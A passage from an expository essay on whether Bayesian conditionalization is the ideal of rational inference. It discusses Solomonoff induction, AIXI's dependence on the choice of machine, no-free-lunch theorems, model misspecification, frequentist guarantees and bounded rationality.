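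The prior isn't itself a method people can use. The mathematician Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous by widening the class of probability assignments to include some that computers can only approximate from below. The wider class contains a universal member. But Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that a method of prediction corresponds to ratios of these probabilities, that the ratios fall outside the class, and that further widening of this kind meets the same obstacle. Someone who relies on approximations has to decide when to stop computing and predict. If they follow a computable rule for stopping, they have an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's recipe defeats.

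Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by inventing theories. In his preferred method, they use the earliest proposed theory that fits all the data so far, and they eventually settle on the true theory if anyone proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that Bayesians are in the same position. If a computer program generates the theories, the recipe defeats Putnam's method too, and if people supply them, a Bayesian can assign credences to the same theories. Either way, a method that computers can run needs theories from outside, as the component claim implies.

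### Which universal machine?

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine, and there are infinitely many universal machines. A defender of the standard claim might still regard the prior as the ideal, even though nobody can compute it, but would have to specify which machine to use.

Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for "every raven is black" takes 10 bits, and the shortest for "the first 100 are black and the rest are white" takes 25. After 100 black ravens, both hypotheses fit perfectly, so the odds between them are still the prior odds, about 33,000 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. Another machine might have a short built-in command for the strange pattern that reversed the two lengths. Someone using that machine would have odds of 33,000 to 1 in favour of the strange hypothesis, on the same evidence.

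Defenders usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. If the 101st raven is black, the user of the second machine loses about 15 bits and recovers. The theorem is reassuring when data is plentiful and the machines are fairly similar, as ordinary programming languages are. But the constant can be any size, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor enough machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. The choice of machine matters most when evidence is scarce, which is also when people most need a good prior.

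The dependence on a choice of machine also weakens the claim that approximating Solomonoff's prior explains a method's success. As Sterkenburg observes, any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the prior on some universal machine. A weather model that is always wrong could therefore be said to approximate the prior just as a successful one could. The advice to approximate the ideal gives almost no guidance until someone justifies a choice of machine, and the reasons for that choice would look much like ordinary assumptions about the problem. The philosopher Sven Neth adds that defenders can't answer the computability objection by appealing to approximation and also answer the objection about machines by appealing to long-run agreement, because approximations need not agree even in the long run.

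### How a bad machine can ruin AIXI

A predictor discovers its mistakes because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but this was false.

Leike and Hutter construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose an agent can press one of two levers in each round. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1 and the right lever gives 1. The agent's machine has a very short program for a world in which pressing the right lever even once means no reward ever again, so the agent starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that world over a normal one. It expects the right lever to give at most 1/21 per round, or about 0.05, so it presses the left one. It receives 0.1, as both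 hypotheses predicted, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 20 to 1, and the agent presses the left lever forever.

Leike and Hutter prove that one can do the same for any computable way of behaving, as long as its reward isn't too close to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an even worse prior, called the Gödel prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all. No other way of behaving dominates AIXI, whichever machine is chosen, but Leike and Hutter show that this kind of optimality holds for *every* way of behaving, because there is always some environment that rewards exactly those choices and punishes all others. The estimator that always answered "30 per cent" was undominated for a similar reason. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

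Excluding such machines as unnatural would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. Requiring that a machine be able to imitate some standard machine with a short program leaves open whether the standard machine is itself natural. That requirement might not exclude the dogmatic machine anyway, because in the lever example that machine needs only about five extra bits to imitate a normal one.

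Another remedy is to make the agent explore. One way is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as though it were true. It would eventually try the right-hand lever. But in some worlds that lever really is disastrous, and Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent with a long-run guarantee has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful. By its own prior, AIXI already explores exactly as much as it should, so any reason for exploring more has to come from outside the theory.

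### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to count against every learning method equally. Three-bit sequences can show how they work. Suppose two methods, a repeater and a contrarian, both guess 0 for the first bit. The repeater then guesses that each bit will be the same as the one before it, and the contrarian guesses that it will be different. The table shows how many wrong guesses each makes.

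| Sequence | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Contrarian | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible methods of guessing makes no mistakes on one of the eight sequences, one mistake on three, two on three, and three on one. This is because, at every step, half of the sequences that fit the data so far continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Wolpert infers that all methods are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's, even if one scientist chooses the learning method that did best in tests and the other chooses the worst.

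Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to averaging over all eight sequences equally. Doing so treats each bit as a separate toss of a fair coin, which is why Ben learned nothing from a hundred black ravens. The theorem therefore shows that all methods are equally good in a world where nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replies that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. That seems to misplace the burden of justification, since he gives no good reason for equal weights, and it is unclear why anyone needs a probability distribution over all possible worlds.

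A weaker result holds without the averaging. For any method that takes only data as its input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Putnam's recipe is one way to find such situations.

But many learning methods take a second input, a set of candidate rules that someone chooses for the problem. A common method is to pick the candidate that made the fewest mistakes on past examples. With N candidates and n independent examples, the chosen candidate's expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln N / (2n)). For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2 percentage points. Picking the candidate with the *most* mistakes gives an expected error rate about equally close to that of the worst candidate. This is a good reason to prefer the candidate with the fewest mistakes, whatever the set of candidates, though it doesn't guarantee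 that any of them is good.

Conditionalization also takes a prior as input, so the no-free-lunch results are not an objection to it as a general rule. They do count against the hope that one computable prior would make it work well on every problem.

### Facts in place of rules

The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that there are any universal rules of induction. In his *material theory of induction*, facts about each subject determine which inferences about it are good. The blog post *John Norton* (2011) describes his example of bismuth. A chemist who melts a few samples and finds that they melt at the same temperature can infer that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element share a melting point. Someone who melts a few candles can't draw the same conclusion about wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Both inferences have the form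 "some A are B, so all A are B", so the form can't be what makes the bismuth inference good.

In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, Norton argues that every attempt at a universal formal theory has failed, including Bayesianism. The philosopher Samir Okasha also rejects universal rules of induction, but he accepts conditionalization because the beliefs it recommends depend on what a person believed before as well as on the data.

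Okasha's position seems better. A Bayesian chemist can express the fact about elements as a high prior credence that all samples melt at the same temperature, and a single careful measurement then nearly settles the matter. Norton's example shows where a good prior comes from, but it doesn't show that updating that prior is wrong.

Norton also has to explain how the chemist knows that samples of an element share a melting point. Presumably she relies on earlier inductions, which depended on other facts. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton grants that there is "something like a regress" here, similar to David Hume's problem of how to justify induction without relying on it. Okasha finds such a regress less troubling than a single untestable assumption about the whole world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, but they agree that a regress of this kind is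 closer to how people justify their conclusions in practice.

### Methods that reach the truth

Formal learning theorists don't look for a universal method either. They take a particular question, list the possible answers and sequences of evidence, and ask which methods are sure to reach the right answer eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) starts with the question of whether all ravens are black. A bold method answers yes after one black raven and changes its answer if a raven of another colour turns up. A sceptical method answers only when the evidence settles the question. If every raven is black, the sceptical method never answers, whereas the bold one is right from the first raven onwards. The bold method therefore reaches the truth about the observed ravens in every case, although its user may never know it has.

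Boldly holding on to a hypothesis until the evidence refutes it doesn't always lead to the truth. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Someone who starts with the first hypothesis will never give it up, even if it is false, because any finite number of black swans could be exceptions. A reliable method is to switch hypotheses whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

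Someone who eventually reaches the truth can still make absurd guesses in the meantime, so learning theorists often add the aim of changing one's mind as seldom as possible. In Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds, either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some unknown time are green and the rest are blue. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald appears will change their mind at most once. Someone who predicts a switch after the third emerald may have to change twice, once when the fourth is green and again if a later one is blue.

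Unlike Solomonoff's prior, this gives a reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis without relying on anyone's language or choice of machine. But it does depend on the list of possibilities, and with a different list the same aim can favour predicting that the emeralds will turn blue.

John Earman conjectured that whenever some method is sure to reach the truth, some Bayesian method is too. Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems with only two kinds of observation, such as green and blue emeralds, but the general case is still open. Bayesian updating can hinder agents with limited powers of calculation, because it requires them to give up a hypothesis as soon as the evidence contradicts it, and they may not be able to tell immediately whether it does. Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte showed in 1995 that this requirement can prevent such agents from reliably assessing certain hypotheses. The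 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it can be better for them to wait and collect more data, which Bayesian updating doesn't allow for.

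## When the truth is not among the hypotheses

When learning theorists prove that a method will reach the truth, they assume that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. *Misspecification* means that none of those hypotheses is true. Someone in that situation can update correctly on every piece of evidence and still end up almost certain of something false.

Suppose Elsa tosses a fair coin 100 times. She thinks its chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.7, and begins with equal credence in each. She gets 50 heads and 50 tails. One head and one tail together have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, if the chance of heads is 0.4, and 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, if it is 0.7. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 8/7. Fifty pairs multiply them by (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794, so Elsa is now 99.9 per cent sure that the chance of heads is 0.4.

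Her predictions have also got worse. Before the first toss she gave heads a probability of 55 per cent, halfway between her two hypotheses. Now she gives it 40 per cent, which is twice as far from the correct figure of 50 per cent. She would have predicted correctly with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of 0.4, but the evidence pushed her odds much higher than that.

Elsa is right that the evidence favours 0.4 over 0.7. Under the logarithmic penalty used earlier for Solomonoff's predictions, someone who always gives a fair coin a 0.4 chance of heads loses an average of 0.03 bits more per toss than someone who gives it 0.5. For someone who always gives it 0.7, the extra loss is 0.13 bits. Statisticians call this average extra loss the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a hypothesis from the truth. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved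 that, under certain conditions, credence concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Updating then leads to the best approximation on the list, though that approximation may still be poor.

There may also be no single best approximation. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider someone who thinks a fair coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. These are equally wrong, but each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are about a million to one. More than a third of the time, 100 tosses of a fair coin put one side ahead by at least ten, which makes the odds at least this extreme for one of the two hypotheses.

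### Small and large worlds

Savage used two proverbs to explain why he restricted his theory to small worlds. "Look before you leap" stands for his theory, in which a person considers every way events might unfold and chooses a plan that covers them all. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for leaving some of the thinking until later. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes his father's admission that planning a picnic or playing chess by the first proverb is "utterly beyond our power". The rules of chess determine every possible position, but there are far too many to examine, and nobody could even list everything that might happen at a picnic.

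In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore uses the distinction between small and large worlds to argue that we have to look beyond Bayesian decision theory for a general account of rational decisions. A world is small if people can always consider every possibility before acting, and large if some possibilities can't be considered in advance. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage called it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. He spent the second half of his book on different methods for large worlds, but most people who know of the attempt consider it a failure.

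Savage's way of finding a prior also suits small worlds. A person imagines various runs of evidence, asks what they would believe after each, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. If Elsa had asked herself what she would think after 50 heads in 100 tosses, she would probably have said that the coin was fair, noticed that her prior ruled this out, and changed the prior. This exercise is easy for a coin, but a scientist can't do it for all the experiments of the next century.

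### Whether more evidence leads to the truth

Bayesians often say that enough data will correct a poor prior. Statisticians call a prior *consistent* for a given hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, credence is certain to concentrate around it as data accumulates. For a coin, a prior is consistent if it gives some weight to every range of values around the true chance of heads. Elsa's prior gives no weight to values near 0.5, so it is not consistent if the coin is fair.

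Joseph Doob published a much more general theorem in 1949. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, explains that it requires little more than that different hypotheses predict different data. If they do, the prior gives a probability of 1 to the set of truths for which it is consistent, so every such Bayesian is certain that they will find the truth. Elsa is certain of this too, because people whose priors leave out the truth still think that Doob's theorem applies to them, as Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*.

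Critics complain that a prior with all its weight on a single value satisfies the theorem, although it is consistent only if that value is the true one. Miller thinks this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior for a problem with finitely many unknown quantities is consistent for all but very few possible true values. But he grants that the theorem can't be used to check whether a particular true value is an exception. With infinitely many unknowns, the exceptions can also form a very large set.

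In 1963 David Freedman showed that Bayesian updating can converge on a wrong answer even when the prior doesn't exclude the truth. He considered a die with infinitely many faces, where the probability of each face is unknown. He constructed a prior that gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the true probabilities, yet leads to near certainty in a different set of probabilities. Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior.

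Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, examined priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In their example, a Bayesian estimates a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors are symmetric around zero but otherwise follow an unknown pattern. The Bayesian has one prior for the quantity and another for the pattern of errors, centred on the *Cauchy curve*, a bell-like curve on which very large errors are fairly common. For some error patterns with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate keeps swinging between a value that is too high and one that is too low, however many measurements there are, while the ordinary average and the median converge on the true value.

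Suppose a rod is 100 millimetres long, each reading is either 98 or 102 with equal chance, and someone assumes that errors follow a Cauchy distribution, where the relative likelihood of an error of size e is 1/(1 + e²). Under the true length, one low and one high reading have a joint relative likelihood of 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25. Under a length of 101.73 millimetres, the errors are 3.73 and 0.27, and the joint relative likelihood is about 1/16. The model therefore treats one small error and one large error as more likely than two moderate ones. A length of 98.27 does equally well, so the estimate favours whichever of these two lengths is closer to the majority of readings, and it keeps switching between them as the majority changes.

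Diaconis and Freedman accept that a statistician who has a precise prior should use it. But few people have precise opinions about infinitely many quantities, so people choose the details of their priors for mathematical convenience. Here those details can outweigh the data, no matter how much data there is. Diaconis and Freedman advise asking "what if?" by inventing data, working out the posterior, and changing the prior if the result is unacceptable. This is close to Savage's procedure.

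Lorraine Schwartz published a more systematic remedy in 1965, a condition that requires the prior to give some weight to hypotheses with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) comments that Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, while a frequentist demands more and so has fewer priors to choose from. Subjective Bayesians also have a reason to demand more, because Diaconis and Freedman prove that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent if and only if people with any other prior are sure that their own predictions will eventually agree with the ones it gives.

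### A false assumption about noise

Sometimes the hypotheses include the right formula for making predictions, and only a background assumption is false. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated such a case, in which the task was to predict an outcome from up to 50 variables, only four of which mattered. The Bayesian method considered formulas with different numbers of variables and assumed that the random noise was the same size for every data point. In fact, a coin toss decided whether each point was noisy or "easy", meaning that the outcome and every variable were exactly zero. The easy points fitted the right formula perfectly, so one might have expected them to help.

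The easy points made the Bayesian predictions worse. Over the first 100 points, their squared error was about three times that of the best available formula, and the method put its credence in formulas with far too many variables. It took much longer to recover from the easy points when it had 100 variables to choose from instead of 50. The same method worked very well when the noise really was constant. Grünwald had earlier proved with John Langford that a Bayesian method never recovers in a more artificial problem.

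Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the evidence count for less:

new credence in H = P(H) × P(E | H)^η / total of the same quantity over all hypotheses.

The exponent η is the *learning rate*. A rate of 1 gives Bayes' theorem, and a rate of 0 ignores the evidence. At a rate of 0.4, Elsa's odds after 100 tosses would be 14 to 1 instead of 794 to 1. The SafeBayes method goes through the data in order and chooses the rate at which hypotheses drawn from each posterior best predict the next point. In a version of the experiment that fitted curves to 100 points, it chose a rate of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was false, and only slightly worse in the main test where the assumption was true. When the data included easy points, it needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did without them, as expected when half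 the points carry little information. Choosing the learning rate by a standard Bayesian technique didn't work.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say it is still unknown how often real data behave like this. Several non-Bayesian ways of choosing a formula also failed on the same data. The bound on extra loss described earlier for Solomonoff's prior holds even if every hypothesis is false. In this experiment, ordinary updating kept its logarithmic penalty low by averaging many bad formulas, but the average predicted poorly by the squared penalty.

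So when the model is false, the best way to update can depend on what the credences will be used for. That is a problem for the standard claim, because conditionalization gives the same answer whatever the use. A defender can reply that the best credences would have covered hypotheses with changing noise. But a statistician who hasn't thought of those hypotheses still has to decide how far to trust the data, and SafeBayes does that better here.

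### Building, checking and replacing models

Gelman and Shalizi think such decisions are a normal part of good Bayesian statistics. They say that every model used in social science is false, and that enough data would show it. Few statisticians think their own models have any chance of being exactly true, so the prior is better seen as another assumption to test than as a record of beliefs.

They illustrate this with Gelman's work on how income affects voting in the American states. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others, but assumed that income made the same difference everywhere. Graphs of the survey answers showed this was wrong. The researchers then let the effect of income vary by state, and found a much bigger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they tried to include ethnic groups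 after the 2008 election, the second model failed too, so they built a more flexible one. Bayesian updating was essential for fitting each model, especially in states with few survey answers, but the researchers never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

One way to check a model is to simulate data from it:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the posterior.
2. Use it to generate an imaginary data set of the same size as the real one.
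3. Repeat this many times, and see whether the real data look out of place among the imaginary ones.

If Elsa did this after her 100 tosses, only about 3 per cent of her imaginary series would have 50 or more heads, which should make her a little suspicious. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, only about one series in ten billion would have 500 or more. She would then know that something was wrong with her hypotheses, but she would not have another to replace them.

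### Can checking be Bayesian?

The statistician Mark Schervish argued that such tests have no role in Bayesian statistics. If Elsa is willing to consider other chances of heads, she should include them and update as usual. If she isn't, no result should make her reject the ones she has. The table compares 0.4 with various alternatives after 50 heads in 100 tosses.

| Alternative to a 0.4 chance of heads | Likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative |
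|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, all equally likely | 4.6 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.96 |

The last two alternatives would lead Elsa to similar estimates of the chance of heads, close to 0.5. Yet the data count clearly against 0.4 when it is compared with one of them, and not at all when it is compared with the other. Gelman and Shalizi object to comparing models by their probabilities because details that hardly affect the conclusions within a model can hugely affect the comparison. A Bayesian can answer that more data settles the matter. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data favor even the vaguest alternative over 0.4 by about 29 million to 1.

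This answer works for coins, where the alternatives are easy to list. In the voting study, nobody could have listed every way income, state and ethnicity might be related. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't help much, since the researchers would need to know how probable the survey answers were if none of their models was true.

Some Bayesians have the opposite worry, that someone who checks a model and then changes it no longer has an honest prior. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian*, its author cites the statistician Stephen Walker, who considers it incoherent to fit several models and pick the one that does best. Doing so ignores the uncertainty about which model is right, and will probably lead to overconfidence. The risk is real, but never switching models would mean keeping one that has visibly failed. Testing the chosen model on fresh data is the obvious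 way to guard against overconfidence.

A graph prompted the researchers to look for a new model. One can always describe a change of model afterwards as an update within some larger hypothesis space, but the researchers didn't have that space at the time. This supports the claim that updating is one component of a larger cycle, the part that fits each model to the data.

### Guarantees that don't depend on a prior

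Methods that work even when all the hypotheses are false would be useful. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that an ideal reasoner should above all be *calibrated*, meaning that things it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. Coherence doesn't ensure this, since Elsa will go on giving heads a 40 per cent probability while it comes up half the time.

The essay also quotes a Bayesian defence, which holds that every coherent forecaster is practically certain of being calibrated in the long run, so calibration gives them no reason to prefer someone else's opinions. Scoring people on short-run calibration can also reward unhelpful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. This example shows that calibration isn't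 enough, but it doesn't excuse poor calibration.

A similar dispute concerns intervals. A method for producing 95 per cent intervals has the right *coverage* if 95 per cent of them contain the true value. In the essay's hypothetical example, a programmer tests such a method on simulated data and finds that only 1 per cent of its intervals contain the true value. The programmer would suspect a bug, even if told that the intervals were coherent.

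Bayesian 95 per cent intervals contain the true value 95 per cent of the time on average if the true values vary as the prior assumes. Suppose the lengths of a factory's rods are normally distributed around the intended length with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and a gauge's errors are normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation. For rods of exactly the intended length, the Bayesian 95 per cent interval contains the true length 99.4 per cent of the time. For rods that are 3 millimetres too long, it contains the true length only 41 per cent of the time. The usual frequentist interval, the reading plus or minus 1.96 millimetres, contains the true length 95 per cent of the time for rods of any length.

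The Bayesian can reply that such long rods are very rare. Over the factory's whole output, the Bayesian intervals are right as often as the frequentist ones, and they are 30 per cent shorter. That is a good reason to use them if the prior comes from records of past rods. If the prior is a guess, or the factory has just changed its machines, the frequentist guarantee is worth the extra width.

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee of this kind for almost any method of prediction. Suppose a company predicts delivery times and sets aside 99 past deliveries that it didn't use to develop its method. It works out the error of its prediction for each one and finds the 95th smallest error, say 12 minutes. Its interval for the next delivery is the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes. If the next delivery is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking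 of all 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the company's model of traffic is false, although a bad model will produce wide intervals.

The guarantee still requires that the order of the 100 deliveries make no difference, so it fails if a new road opens. It also holds only on average over all deliveries, so the intervals could be too narrow for every delivery in snow. A Bayesian commenter on the essay adds that frequentist criteria can conflict, and that Bayesian methods usefully narrow the choice. The company could combine the two approaches by making Bayesian predictions and setting the width of the intervals from past errors. The essay also concludes that a Bayesian with good frequentist properties seems closest to the ideal.

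### Randomized experiments

Medical researchers usually decide at random which patients receive a new drug, but it is hard to see why an ideal Bayesian would. The expected utility of tossing a coin between two plans is the average of their expected utilities, so it can't be higher than that of the better plan. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who considered this a serious fault in Bayesian theory. He thought the theory ignored the difference between events that a mechanism makes equally probable and events that merely seem equally probable to someone who knows nothing about them.

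Suppose a useless drug goes to 500 of 1,000 patients. Half the patients have a mild form of the disease, from which 80 per cent recover, and half have a severe form, from which 40 per cent recover. If doctors choose who gets the drug, they might give it to 400 mild cases and 100 severe ones. Then 72 per cent of the treated patients recover, compared with 48 per cent of the others. A Bayesian whose hypotheses don't include severity will become almost certain that the drug works. If the doctors toss a coin for each patient instead, each group will have about 250 patients of each kind, and about 60 per cent of both groups will recover. Tossing a coin protects against the error even if nobody has thought of severity.

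Bayesians can reply with Donald Rubin's 1978 argument, cited by Gelman and Shalizi, that random assignment makes a Bayesian's own conclusions more robust. If doctors choose which patients get the treatment, a Bayesian has to model how they chose, and any mistake in that model can spoil the result. Assigning patients by coin flip avoids this problem because the assignment mechanism is known. An ideal reasoner who had considered every way doctors might choose would not need the coin, so randomization doesn't refute the standard claim. Updating also remains useful after randomization. If chance puts 280 severe cases in one group and 220 in the other, a statistician who knows this should take it into account.

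## Rationality with limited time and memory

Someone with good hypotheses, a sensible prior and trustworthy evidence still has to work out the posterior. This took one multiplication in the pump example. No computer could finish the calculation for large problems, and even for small ones the answer may not be worth the time it takes. People and machines are *bounded agents*, with limited time, memory and computing power.

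### Why exact updating takes too long

Suppose a mechanic is considering 30 possible faults in an engine, each either present or absent. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, and a complete prior includes a probability for each. In general, n yes-or-no propositions have 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 propositions have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most faults have little to do with one another, so the mechanic can use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one proposition to another means that the second depends directly on the first. If each fault depends directly on at most two others, the mechanic needs at most four numbers per fault, or 120 altogether.

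A short description can still require a long calculation. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is *NP-hard*, meaning that any method that is fast for every network could also quickly solve a huge class of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

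Lecture notes from the University of Illinois explain the connection by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is whether W, X, Y and Z can be true or false in some combination that meets three conditions:

- X or Y or Z is true.
- X is true, or Y is false, or Z is false.
- X or W or Y is true.

The network has a node for each letter, a node for each condition, and a final node that is true only if all the conditions hold. Suppose each letter has a prior probability of 1/2 of being true. Eleven of the 16 combinations meet all three conditions, so the final node has a probability of 11/16. If no combination worked, the probability would be zero. Anyone who could quickly calculate this probability for every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, even with hundreds of letters and thousands of conditions.

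Cooper's result is about the worst case, and some useful networks are easy, such as chains in which each state depends only on the one before. Settling for less than an exact answer does not make the problem easy in general. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* cites a proof that approximate inference is also NP-hard, and *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding just the most probable combination of values is too.

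If people ought to do only what they can do, the procedure claim fails for many large problems. The standard claim survives, but it doesn't specify what a bounded agent should do instead.

### Searching until an option is good enough

Simon's answer was *satisficing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this as considering options until one reaches an *aspiration level*, a threshold for what is good enough.

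Suppose someone is looking for a flat. The flats are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100 points, and each viewing takes time and trouble equivalent to 2 points.

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average quality of the flat chosen | Quality minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

Someone who viewed 50 flats and took the best would get an average quality of 98 points but lose 100 points for the viewings, at 2 points each. The best aspiration level is 80, because someone who has found a flat of that quality has a one-in-five chance that the next will be better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore 2 points, equal to the points lost by making it.

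Satisficing is a form of expected-utility maximization when someone knows how quality varies and calculates the best minimum to accept, given the time and effort of searching. Economists often conclude that all satisficing works this way, but Simon was more interested in people who can't do this calculation. A newcomer to a city might pick a minimum acceptable quality and lower it if nothing suitable turns up. This is realistic, but it doesn't explain what makes one starting minimum better than another, and someone who holds out for a near-perfect option will do badly.

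### When to stop thinking

The British statistician I. J. Good defined *type II rationality* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", a definition Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a form of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning, that lets programs determine when to stop calculating. The program treats each calculation as an action that takes time, and continues only while the expected gain from another calculation outweighs the time it would take.

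Suppose the workshop's owner is choosing between two suppliers, Marsh and Dale. On a rough estimate, Marsh would save £500 a year and Dale £460. By spending an hour on Dale's price list, the owner could find out whether Dale would actually save £560 or £360, which they think equally likely. If it is £560, the owner will choose Dale and gain £60. If it is £360, the owner will choose Marsh, as they would have done anyway. The expected gain is therefore £30, so the hour is worth spending if it costs £20.

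Now suppose Dale's figure is £560. Another hour might move Marsh's figure up or down by £50, but Dale would be better either way. The extra hour is worth nothing, because it can't change the choice.

Considering one calculation at a time can also lead the owner to stop too soon. Suppose the owner can do two short checks instead of one long calculation, and each will move Dale's figure up or down by £30. One check can raise the figure to at most £490, which isn't enough to change the choice. But there is a one-in-four chance that the two checks together will raise it to £520, which makes the pair worth £5. An owner who looks only one step ahead will do neither, even if each costs only £1. Russell and Subramanian accept that methods like this are useful, but see no reason to think they are optimal.

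A deeper objection is that deciding whether to think also takes thought. Before estimating what an hour with the price list is worth, the owner could ask whether the estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Critics of utilitarianism raised the same objection to calculating consequences. Savage suspected that including the time and effort of thinking in his theory would lead to paradox, though he couldn't prove it.

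One reply is that people can stop the regress with little effort. The owner can adopt a rule of spending at most a minute on deciding whether to spend an hour. The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it never adds more than a minute of thought. This seems right as practical advice, and past experience can support the rule. But the reply doesn't show that following the rule is the best thing to do in any particular case, as type II rationality requires. Finding the best way to think about a decision can be harder than making the decision. Good suggested a fairly simple way for a chess program to control its search, but the method was far from optimal, and Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how an agent that considers only one decision at a time could justify using it.

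### Judging programs instead of decisions

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the program that makes the decisions. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better, on average, in the situations the agent will face. This differs from requiring the program to reach the ideal answer eventually. They note that a chess program could meet that requirement and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

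They illustrate bounded optimality with an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version, a camera reads the address on each letter while a belt carries it towards a gate. Half the letters reach the gate after 0.3 seconds and half after 1 second, and the program can't tell in advance how long a letter will take. A quick method of reading takes 0.1 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. A slow one takes 0.5 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. Any letter that reaches the gate unread goes to the wrong place.

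| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Slow method only | 47.5% |
| Quick method only | 80% |
| Quick method, then the slow one if there is time | 87.5% |

The best of these programs doesn't compute how long to spend on each letter, so no regress arises while it runs. Its designer had to work that out, but only once. Over a million letters, the program sorts 75,000 more correctly than the quick method alone, which could justify months of design work.

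The regress hasn't entirely gone away, because designers also have limited time and must decide when to stop looking for a better program. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct bounded-optimal programs only for a simple class of machines. They also define a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine. A designer may therefore be unable to reach bounded optimality. But bounded optimality has an advantage over the Bayesian ideal, because at least one program meets it on any machine with a finite list of possible programs. This partly answers Chapman's doubt about norms that nobody can satisfy.

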